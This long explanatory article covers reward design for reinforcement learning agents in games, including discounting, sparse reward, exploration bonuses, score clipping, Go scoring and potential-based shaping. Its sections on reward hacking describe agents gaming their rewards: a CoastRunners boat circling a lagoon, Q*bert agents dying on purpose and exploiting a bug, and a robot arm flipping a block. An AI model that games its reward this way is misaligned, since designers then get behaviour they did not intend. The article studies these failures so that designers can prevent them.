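# Reward design for exploration and novelty in game-playing reinforcement learning agents

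## How a game-playing agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Researchers have tested the method on games from early on, because a computer can easily replay a game millions of times and most games keep score. Besides using the score, a designer can reward the agent for picking up items, reaching new places, encountering events it failed to predict, or gaining influence over its surroundings. Agents trained on these different rewards play differently. The choice of reward matters most in games where points are rare, because an agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from.

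### The basic terms in a small dungeon

In a dungeon game, a hero explores square rooms with a torch that lights only the current room. The *state* is the full situation of the game: the hero's position and health, the location of every monster and coin, and which doors are locked. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent, here the contents of the lit room. Two rooms may look identical but require different moves, a problem that Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calls perceptual aliasing. Agents cope by using memory. Some take the last few screens as input, and others keep a running summary of the past in a recurrent neural network.

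At each step the agent picks an *action*, such as going north or picking something up. The game moves to a new state and returns a reward, perhaps 1 for a coin and 0 for most other steps. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. A policy can be rigid (always take the east door) or a set of probabilities (take the east door 70% of the time). In most current agents the policy is a neural network, and the agent learns by adjusting the network's internal numbers. An *episode* is one play of the game, from the entrance until the agent dies, wins or reaches a time limit. The dungeon then resets.

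The agent does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the step after it, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, if it is fifteen steps ahead and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps ahead, so the agent has a slight incentive to collect rewards sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the game will end at the next step, which makes 0.99 a sensible setting when a game is expected to last about a hundred steps.

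The discount factor γ can determine how the hero plays. Suppose the hero comes to a fork. Two steps to the west, a purse worth 3 points lies on a trapdoor that ends the episode. Fifteen steps to the east, a chest worth 10 points stands beside the exit. With γ at 0.99, the chest is worth 8.6 after discounting and the purse 2.9, so the best policy is to go east. With γ at 0.9 and the same game and scoring, the chest is worth 2.1 and the purse 2.4, so the best policy is to take the purse.

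The *value function* gives the return that the agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy. At the fork, with γ at 0.99, the value is 8.6 for a policy that always goes east, 2.9 for one that always goes west, and about 5.8 for one that tosses a coin. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate V of these values and correct it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the room the hero has just left, s′ is the room it has just entered, and η is a small learning rate. The first time the hero opens the chest, the estimate for the room in front of it goes up. On a later visit the estimate for the room before that one goes up too, and the increases gradually spread back towards the entrance. If the estimates start at zero and the hero never opens the chest, every term inside the bracket is zero and the agent learns nothing.

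### The reward and the measure of good play

A designer can train an agent on one measure and judge it by another. For example, a designer might care about games won, or about how much of the dungeon the hero explores, but reward the agent for collecting coins. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto advise designers to keep the two measures close together. In their view, the reward should express what the designer wants and leave the agent to find out how to achieve it. In chess, for example, they warn that an agent rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them even if it loses the game.

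Yet an agent sometimes does better on the designer's measure when its reward differs from that measure. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two formally. A fitness function measures how well the agent does over its whole life, while a reward function drives its learning. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness over a range of environments. In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Many led to more eating than the best reward function based on hunger alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The penalty had to be small, because some rewards made drinking so attractive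 that the agent no longer ate often enough.

In their other experiment, the food was in boxes, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave reward for opening a box even when it was empty. When food appeared, an agent with that reward had already learned how to get it, whereas an agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning.

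Part of this result was guaranteed. The search included the rewards based on eating alone, so the best reward it found could not do worse than they did. The experiments show how large the gain was and what kind of behaviour the winning rewards encouraged. The worlds were tiny, though, and testing thousands of rewards over whole lifetimes would take a great deal of computation in a large game. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, connect the benefit to the agent's limitations, because a well-chosen internal reward helps an imperfect learner serve the designer's goal. This does not refute the warning about chess. Rewarding something other than the goal can help or mislead, and the designer needs a separate measure of play to tell which has happened.

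### Why random trial fails when reward is sparse

Suppose now that the dungeon is a corridor with twenty forks. Each fork has two doors, the wrong door ends the episode, and the only treasure lies behind the last correct door. A player who chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. After about 727,000 episodes, half of such players would still have found nothing. Ten more forks would make success about a thousand times less likely. This is an extreme case of *sparse reward*, in which the agent receives a reward only after a long sequence of correct actions, with no earlier signal that it is making progress.

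Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem into a standard test called "deep sea". The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. It earns a reward of 1 only if it moves right at every step. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, so the penalties for the full journey add up to a hundredth of the reward. But until the agent first completes the journey, these penalties are its only feedback. The researchers compared three agents on grids of up to fifty rows, and only Bootstrapped DQN, an algorithm designed for exploration, performed well as the grids grew.

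The usual way to increase exploration is to add randomness. An ε-greedy agent takes the action it currently rates best, except that with a small probability ε (epsilon) it acts at random. *Langevin DQN* (2020) explains why this does not help in deep sea. Until the agent has reached the treasure once, nothing it has learned favors the path there, so its actions are in effect random whatever the value of ε, and the time to first success grows in proportion to 2ᴺ. The penalty for moving right makes exploration harder still. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a plain actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and a value function together, could not get beyond a depth of about 14 within 100,000 episodes. The paper's proposed method reached the goal at depth 250 within a million episodes in 99 of 100 runs, whereas random play would need roughly 10⁷⁵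 episodes.

This gap is possible because the better agents use what they have already tried. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) calls this directed exploration, in contrast to undirected exploration, which relies on chance. One simple way to direct exploration is optimism. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes an agent that assumes an unopened chest holds treasure until experience proves otherwise, and therefore masters a task of length N within N episodes. In the corridor, an agent that remembers every wrong door and always prefers an untried one fails at most once per fork, so it fails at most twenty times, compared with a million times for the random player.

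The corridor example makes this solution look a little better than it is. The corridor has few rooms, and the agent can recognise each of them. In a game with a moving picture, the agent may never see exactly the same screen twice, so someone has to decide what counts as untried. The example also exaggerates the difficulty, since most games let the agent recover from a wrong turn and offer more than one way forward.

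### Intrinsic reward

One way to build directed exploration into an agent is to reward the agent for exploring. *Extrinsic reward* comes from the game or the task, like the coins in the dungeon. *Intrinsic reward* comes from the agent's own experience or from a learned model, independently of the task's reward. For example, the agent might receive a small reward for entering a room for the first time.

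The term comes from psychology. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without any outside reward, and he proposed an intrinsic drive to explain it. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into reinforcement learning four decades later. By his own account (Schmidhuber, 2010), his 1990 agents earned reward in proportion to the errors of a model that predicted their surroundings. An agent rewarded this way will linger wherever events are random, so *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) instead rewarded improvement in the model's reliability. He tested this version in a world of 100 states, some of which behaved randomly. The model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. He did not test whether learning about the world faster also helped the agent at a task.

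In the mid-2000s, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Barto and Chentanez, tested intrinsic reward in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The only extrinsic reward came when the monkey cried out. This took fourteen steps, including turning on the light to find the music block, starting the music, turning the light off again and kicking the ball into the bell. One agent also received intrinsic reward for changes in light or sound that it had not predicted. It began with the light switch and moved on to harder tasks as its predictions improved and the intrinsic reward fell, storing what it learned as reusable skills. Across 100 repetitions, it learned the monkey task far more easily than an agent with extrinsic reward alone. However, the stored skills partly explain this improvement, and the researchers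 had chosen in advance to reward changes in light and sound.

The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is not entirely clear. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (an article with the same title as the playroom study), concluded that no firm computational feature separates the two, and that rewarded behaviours differ only in how directly they contribute to success. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is stricter, counting a reward as intrinsic only if it depends solely on what the agent observes during its lifetime. By that standard, a bonus for new rooms would not qualify if it relied on a room number taken from the game's memory.

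In practice researchers mostly use the two kinds together. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the usual formula, here in slightly simpler letters:

r = e + βi

At each step, the agent trains on the reward r = e + βi, where e is the extrinsic reward, i is the intrinsic reward, and the coefficient β (beta) sets how much i counts relative to e. If a coin is worth 1 point, a new room earns an intrinsic reward of 1, and β is 0.1, then ten new rooms count as much as one coin. If β is zero, the agent plays only for the score. An intrinsic reward added to the score in this way is called an *exploration bonus*. Designers typically set β by hand, although according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the right balance may vary with the task and the stage of training. The best policy for r is not guaranteed to be the best policy for e, unless the added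 reward takes a special form called potential-based shaping.

### The test games

Most experiments on these rewards use a few sets of games. The oldest set is several dozen games for the Atari 2600 console. The agent sees the screen as a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, which many agents shrink and convert to greyscale, as *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) describes. The most notorious Atari game for exploration is Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer must climb ladders and ropes and avoid a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points.

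MiniGrid is a family of small puzzles on a grid, with keys, doors and a goal square that usually provides the only reward. NetHack, first released in 1987, displays a deep dungeon in text characters. It generates a new dungeon for every game, and death is final, so an agent can't rely on a memorised route.

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, from collecting a sapling to mining a diamond. Craftax is a much faster and larger remake that adds dungeon floors like those in NetHack. Both borrow from Minecraft, a three-dimensional world of blocks in which players dig, build and make tools. Minecraft players choose their own goals, so researchers who train agents in the game have to supply the reward themselves.

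## The game's score as reward, and why it can produce reckless play

Most Atari games keep score, so a researcher who needs a reward can simply use the score. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the usual definition, in which the reward at each frame is the increase in score:

r = score after the frame − score before it

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score.

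The game's score is appealing as a reward largely because it is convenient. The game already computes it, one rule applies to dozens of games, and human scores offer a standard of comparison. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), one network design with the same settings learned seven games, including Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The algorithm, called DQN (deep Q-network), estimates the return that will follow each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. According to *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017), by 2015 DQN had outperformed earlier learning methods on nearly all the Atari games its designers tried, and human players on most.

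These successes came mainly in games that give points often. Breakout awards points for every brick, so even a clumsy player soon scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be several hundred steps apart. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) lists results for Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN. Rainbow averaged 417 points in Breakout, where an average human scores 30, but only 384 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the average human scores 4,753.

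### Reward clipping and lost lives

Raw scores vary widely in scale between games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is worth up to 1,600. Larger rewards produce larger learning updates, so settings that suit one game may ruin learning in another. DQN's designers solved this with *reward clipping*, which changes every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. They acknowledged that the agent could then no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

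Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores instead of how much. Pohlen and colleagues illustrate this with a one-throw version of Bowling, in which clipping makes hitting one pin worth as much as hitting all ten. In the full game, Rainbow, which learns from clipped rewards, averaged 30 points, compared with 35 for random play. Pohlen and colleagues' own agent, trained on unclipped scores, averaged 216, but it had also learned from human demonstrations, so clipping may not account for the whole difference.

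Clipping also changes how much reward an agent loses by dying, because a dead agent can't collect any more. Suppose an agent in Ms. Pac-Man can either catch a 1,600-point ghost and lose its last life, or stay alive and eat fifty pellets worth 10 points each. Ignoring discounting, the ghost is the better choice under the original score, by 1,600 points to 500. After clipping, the ghost is worth 1 and the pellets are worth 50 in total, so staying alive is better. Clipping can instead favor the fatal path if that path leads to several small prizes and the safe one leads to a single large bonus.

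A second change to DQN's training more directly affects how much the agent loses by dying. Many Atari games give the player several lives, but during training the loss of any life counted as the end of the episode. The update rule for the value function therefore set the value of the next state to zero after a death, so the agent learned as if it could earn nothing more.

The effect of a fatal mistake on the agent's return can depend heavily on whether losing a life ends the episode. Take an agent that scores 1 point at every step, with γ at 0.99 and two spare lives that would last 1,000 steps each. Its discounted return is about 100. If a lost life ends the episode, the agent loses all of that when it makes a fatal mistake. If the game continues with the next life, the agent keeps scoring, and the mistake only makes the game end sooner. That end is at least 2,000 steps away, so the discounted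 loss is less than a millionth of a point.

Roderick and colleagues trained agents with and without the rule. In Breakout, the agent with the rule improved much faster, but the agent without it reached similar scores about halfway through training, with more variation. In Seaquest, a more complex submarine game, the agent with the rule did better throughout. They also raised two objections to the rule. First, the state in which a new life begins depends on how the last one went, since a Breakout player who has broken many bricks starts the next life with fewer left. Second, the rule gives the agent information that many other tasks would not provide.

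Other researchers have been warier of the rule. *Dopamine* (2018) describes a widely used software framework for such experiments that leaves the rule off by default. The rule helps in some of the simpler games but hinders learning in others, because the agent cannot learn the full consequences of losing a life. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) goes further and treats scores from agents trained with and without this signal as not comparable. So when two studies disagree about how cautious a score-trained agent is, it is worth checking how each handled lives.

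### CoastRunners and Q*bert

The boat-racing game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. Most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's researchers included the game in an internal set of racing tests, assuming that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could achieve by completing the course in the normal way.

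The agent lost no points for fires and collisions, or too few to matter, so it had little reason to avoid them. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the loop to badly designed shaping, in which rewards meant to guide the boat along the course changed the best policy to going in circles. Potential-based shaping rules this out, because a loop that returns the boat to where it started yields no net gain. OpenAI's account covers only one game, so it doesn't show how common such loops are.

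A second example comes from Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and clears each level by changing their colours. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play it with an evolution strategy, which needs no value function or discount factor. In each round they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, let each copy play an episode, and combined the 50 highest-scoring copies into the next network. They did not clip rewards, and each episode continued until the agent had lost all its lives.

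One of the resulting agents collected some points and then stopped trying to clear the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life. The agent repeated this over and over. Roderick and colleagues had written a few months earlier that it was hard to imagine a game in which the best policy would be to lose a life, but here the extra life replaced the lost one. If the episode had ended at the first death, the agent could not have gained from the cycle.

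Another agent found and exploited a bug. After it cleared the first level, it hopped around, seemingly at random, and then the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million. The trick was unreliable, and the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games. The other two training runs with the same settings produced networks that averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points.

The unclipped score also encouraged risky play in Alien. The best agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear to kill them for points as they arrived. But the agent could not tell when its invincibility had run out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues observe that agents that learn from unclipped scores concentrate on the largest rewards, sometimes at the expense of the game's main goal.

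### Three causes of reckless play

An agent may play recklessly because reckless play earns the highest score, because discounting makes later rewards count for almost nothing, or because the agent has settled on a poor strategy even though a careful one would score higher. These causes need different remedies.

In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon earns more points than racing, so a better learning algorithm would only circle more efficiently. The remedy is to change the reward. The same is probably true of baiting enemies in Q*bert, although nobody has shown that it is the highest-scoring way to play. Krakovna and colleagues make the general point that a weak algorithm may miss a loophole that a strong one finds, so the reward has to be more accurate as algorithms improve.

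Discounting can make an agent reckless even when the score favours care. Suppose that in the dungeon game each new level pays 50 points. A hero who dives straight for the stairs survives each descent with probability 0.6. The chance of surviving two descents is 0.6², and so on, so diving is worth

50 × (0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + …) = 50 × 0.6/0.4 = 75

A hero who first spends 300 steps training on weak monsters survives each descent with probability 0.9. The same sum then comes to 50 × 0.9/0.1, or 450, and the hero descends nine levels on average instead of one and a half. But all these points arrive at least 300 steps later. Ignoring the time spent between levels, the careful plan is worth

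450 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 22 with γ at 0.99

450 × 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 333 with γ at 0.999

With γ at 0.99, the agent should dive, because diving has a discounted value of 75 and training only 22, but with γ at 0.999 it should train. The two plans have equal value when γ is about 0.994. An agent that dives at 0.99 has learned its task correctly, yet it would finish with a sixth of the points it could have had. Agents rewarded for score have also dived in NetHack, though the cause may be different.

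The Atari game Skiing poses a similar problem. The player races downhill between pairs of flags, and the game adds five seconds to the final time for each missed gate, but only at the finish. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) estimates that γ has to be at least about 1 − 1/500, or 0.998, for an agent to learn this effectively. With γ at 0.99, a five-second penalty 500 steps ahead counts for about 0.03 seconds. A low γ also gives the agent an incentive to finish later, because delay makes the penalty count for less, and longer runs require a higher γ.

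Raising γ can make learning unstable. Pohlen and colleagues report that 0.99 used to be the highest value at which agents learned stably on all the Atari games. They reached 0.999 by adding a training term that discouraged each update from changing the agent's estimate for the next state. This extended the agent's effective planning horizon from about 100 steps to about 1,000. Without the term, the agent learned faster at first, but later its performance collapsed.

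Even with a suitable score and a high γ, an agent may never discover the careful strategy. Suppose training in the dungeon has no effect until the 300th step. A hero who stops training after 150 steps is no stronger than before and has only delayed the dive, which lowers the dive's value from 75 to about 65 with γ at 0.999. After enough unfinished attempts, the agent will learn not to train. Researchers call diving immediately a *local optimum* in this case, meaning that every small change to the strategy makes it worse although a much better strategy exists.

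Most of the Seaquest agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained ended up in this position. They dived to the bottom of the sea and fired left and right, occasionally hitting something, but soon died because they did not respond to their falling oxygen. The best Seaquest agent in the study averaged about 2,850 points, whereas DQN had averaged about 5,300, so the score did not favour this way of playing. Discounting cannot explain it either, because evolution strategies do not use it.

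In Road Runner, the player has to escape a pursuing coyote, which is easy on the first level. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents that learn to die at a precise moment so that they repeat part of Level 1 instead of moving on to Level 2. They score more this way because Level 2 takes a long time to master. The paper calls this a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck. The Q*bert agent also kills itself for points, but it might bait its enemies even better if it became more skilful, whereas the Road Runner agent would presumably stop dying on purpose if it learned to play Level 2 well.

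A designer could look for the cause of reckless play by having a person or a simple script play carefully and comparing the results with the agent's. If careful play earns fewer points, the problem is the score. If it earns more points but a lower discounted return, the problem is the discount factor γ. If it earns more points and a higher discounted return, the agent has not learned well enough, and more exploration might help.

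### When one reward can stand in for another

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. The lagoon loop is a clear case, but the suffocating submarine is not, because its reward was low.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the idea in formal terms. They compare a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the agent learns from. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one of the two rewards, and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

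J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. In CoastRunners, switching from racing to circling raises the score and lowers the chance of finishing. If no such switch exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. It sometimes scores a better and a worse outcome equally, but it never ranks the worse one higher. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be either hackable or unhackable.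 If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

The robot's policies are lists of rooms. Game-playing agents usually have many more policies to choose from, because they can take actions with any probability. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose among all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives all policies the same value. So a proxy that simplifies the true reward in any useful way will rank some pair of policies in the opposite order.

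One short version of the proof covers agents that can also take their past into account. Suppose two rewards never disagree, and neither rates all policies equally. Then they share a best policy and a worst one. An agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of the game and follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Under each reward, any other policy π must be exactly as good as one of these mixtures. If π matches the mixture with λ = 0.4 under the first reward and the one with λ = 0.6 under the second, then the mixture with λ = 0.5 is better than π under the first reward and worse under the second, which contradicts the assumption. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies identically.

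Skalse and colleagues stated that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies and at least two of them behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition. If each policy is treated as a point given by its average number of visits to each state and action, the points must not all lie on one line. Two policies fail this test because two points always lie on one line. If the true reward ranks one policy above the other, a proxy can only give the same ranking, reverse it or rank them equally, which leaves no room for a useful simplification.

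These theorems are little help in predicting how often hacking happens. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy need not be hacked. The definition counts disagreements between the proxy and the true reward even if the agent would never encounter them in training. It also counts harmless ones, such as when the proxy undervalues excellent behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test, which starts from a base policy, such as typical human play, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy does worse by the true reward than the base policy. Under this test, the CoastRunners agent hacked its reward, assuming ordinary players usually finish the race. A somewhat greedy agent that collected extra targets and still finished ahead of ordinary players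 would not count as reward hacking.

### Points and wins in Go

Go offers a cleaner comparison than a racing game because both rewards, one for winning and one for points, come from the same final position. The player with more points wins, regardless of the margin. The strongest programs learn only from a reward for winning. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes a side effect of this reward, which is that programs play slack moves when they are ahead and often win by a small margin.

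For a perfect player, a reward for points would fix this and do no harm. A player who can guarantee a positive margin can guarantee a win, so maximising the guaranteed margin never turns a won game into a loss. But when the player is unsure what will happen, maximising the average margin can lead to more losses. Suppose one plan wins by half a point 95 percent of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average margin of 0.45. A riskier plan wins by 40 points 30 percent of the time and otherwise loses by 10, for an average of 5. A reward for points favours the riskier plan even though it usually loses, so points and wins are a hackable pair, meaning that a change of plan can raise the average of one while lowering the average of the other.

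*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on a small nine-by-nine board. The researchers modified Leela Zero, an open-source program that learns by playing against itself, to predict the final difference in points instead of the winner. The modified program trained on 1.4 million games. A new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55 percent of 400 games between them, so selection still depended partly on winning.

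The resulting program was about 1,500 Elo rating points weaker than SAI, a program that had learned from wins and losses over a similar number of games. That gap implies it would win fewer than one in 5,000 games against SAI. The points-trained program also lost 14 of 15 games to one of the researchers, a strong amateur, despite holding a clear advantage several times. It played directly and aggressively. It would not sacrifice a few stones for a better result later, and in balanced positions it sometimes lost by trying to enlarge its margin when it could have settled for a narrow victory.

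A points reward would be expected to produce this kind of overreaching, but the experiment does not prove that the reward caused the whole gap in strength. Pasqualini and colleagues did only one training run, on a small board, and the program stopped improving early, even after they enlarged its network. Some of its losses may therefore reflect poor learning. A single point can decide who wins, so a small error in predicting the score can lose the game.

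A points reward can still be useful as a supplement to a reward for winning. KataGo, the Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), maximises the sum of a term for winning and a smaller term for the score margin, which levels off as the margin grows. This rewards picking up easy extra points but gives little incentive to risk the game for a huge win.

### Where score works and where boldness is right

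Memorable failures like the lagoon loop can make score seem a less reliable reward than it is. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of CoastRunners that imperfect proxies often work well. Game designers usually give points for things that good players do, such as breaking bricks or shooting invaders. Even clipping suits many Atari games, according to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), because the game often calls for collecting many rewards of any size. And if an experiment is meant to test a learning algorithm, a high score is the goal, however the agent gets it.

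Bold play can also be the right choice. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the poker program Libratus beat champion players in 2017 with aggressive oversized bets that were not part of top-level play at the time. In the dungeon, diving is right if training improves the chance of survival too little. With γ at 0.999, 300 steps of training are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of surviving each descent from 0.6 to more than about 0.67. If the game stops after 300 steps, training for that long is never worthwhile.

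A reward for points can even make an agent too timid. Suppose an agent playing Go is behind and can either lose by 5 points for certain or try an attack that wins by 1 point 20 percent of the time and otherwise loses by 40. The attack has an average margin of about −32, so an agent rewarded for points will accept the narrow defeat, while one rewarded only for winning will attack, because losing by 40 is no worse for it than losing by 5.

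## Rewards for items and milestones

When a game's score is missing or misleading, a designer can list other things to reward. A *milestone reward* is given for a step of progress that the designer has chosen, such as picking up a key, making a tool or reaching a new town. Milestones help most where other rewards are rare. Suppose a small reward lies behind every correct door in the corridor with twenty forks. An agent that repeats whatever has earned reward then needs two tries per fork on average, so it fails about twenty times in total instead of about a million.

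### Four ways to reward a key

Small details in a milestone reward can change what the agent does. For example, suppose a hero stands over a key, next to a locked chest. Opening the chest uses up the key, earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Picking up the key, dropping it and opening the chest each take one step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The hero can juggle the key (alternate between picking it up and dropping it forever), hoard it (pick it up and stand still forever), or pick it up and open the chest. The table gives the discounted return of each plan under four ways of rewarding the key.

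| Reward for the key | Juggle | Hoard | Open the chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every pick-up | 50.3 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| 1 for the first pick-up only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| 0.2 for every step that ends with the key in hand | 10.1 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| 1 for every pick-up, −1 for every loss | 0.5 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

If every pick-up earns a reward, juggling the key is worth almost five times as much as opening the chest. If holding the key earns a reward, the best plan is to hoard it, because using it would end the reward. A penalty for losing the key removes the gain from juggling, but it also discourages the hero from using the key for anything worth less than the penalty. If the chest contained only 0.5, the hero would do better to leave it shut.

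Rewarding only the first pick-up looks safest here, and many of the projects below do something similar. But the same action then earns a reward of 1 or 0 depending on what happened earlier in the episode, so the agent needs to remember, or be able to see, which milestones it has already reached.

An agent may also pass the designer's test for a milestone without reaching the milestone. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

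### Potential-based shaping

Something similar to juggling happened in a well-known 1998 experiment. Randløv and Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and they added a reward for progress towards it. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward on each lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to added rewards that lack a particular form. To use this form, the designer first chooses a *potential* Φ (phi), a function that assigns a number to every state. It might count the subgoals reached so far, or rise as the agent gets closer to the goal. Whenever the game moves from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives an extra reward on top of the game's own:

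F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. The theorem is that it leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term, like the sections of a telescope sliding into one another. If the episode lasts T steps, only the two ends remain:

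γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does in between. The agent does not choose where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The same argument applies from any later state. It also holds in a game that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because the discounted potential of later states then shrinks to zero.

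Let Φ be 1 while the hero holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key then gives a reward of 0.99, each further step of holding it gives −0.01, and dropping it gives −1. Juggling is now worth 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0 per round, and hoarding is also worth exactly 0. Opening the chest is worth 9.9, the same as with no reward for the key.

An agent that returns to a state s after n steps receives a total discounted shaping reward of (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is a small loss if the potential is positive and a gain if it is negative. Even when it is a gain, the agent does no better by staying away from the goal. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, a hero who stands still ten squares away earns 0.1 per step, which adds up to 10 after discounting over an endless game. A hero who walks straight to the goal earns the same 10 from shaping, plus the reward at the goal.

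The potential must be zero once the episode is over. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(final state) differs between policies, and the agent can gain reward by choosing how and when the game ends. For example, the hero might pick up the key and then jump into a pit. If the potential falls to zero at death, the hero loses all the reward it got for the key. If the designer leaves the potential at 1 because the hero still has the key, the hero keeps γ², or 0.98. That leftover shrinks with every step the hero survives, so an agent that has not yet discovered the chest has a reason to die as soon as it has the key.

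*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the game, any added reward that does not have this form may change which policy is best. It does not always do so. For example, the reward for the first pick-up only is not potential-based, yet opening the chest remains the best plan.

It may seem odd that shaping can speed up learning when it adds the same amount to every policy. The reason is that the agent gets feedback sooner. Wiewiora (2011) proves that shaping has the same effect on an agent's learning updates as starting its value estimates at the potential instead of at zero. One can see why from the update rule for the value function. With shaping, the rule is

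V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

If W stands for V + Φ, this becomes

W(s) ← W(s) + η[r + γW(s′) − W(s)]

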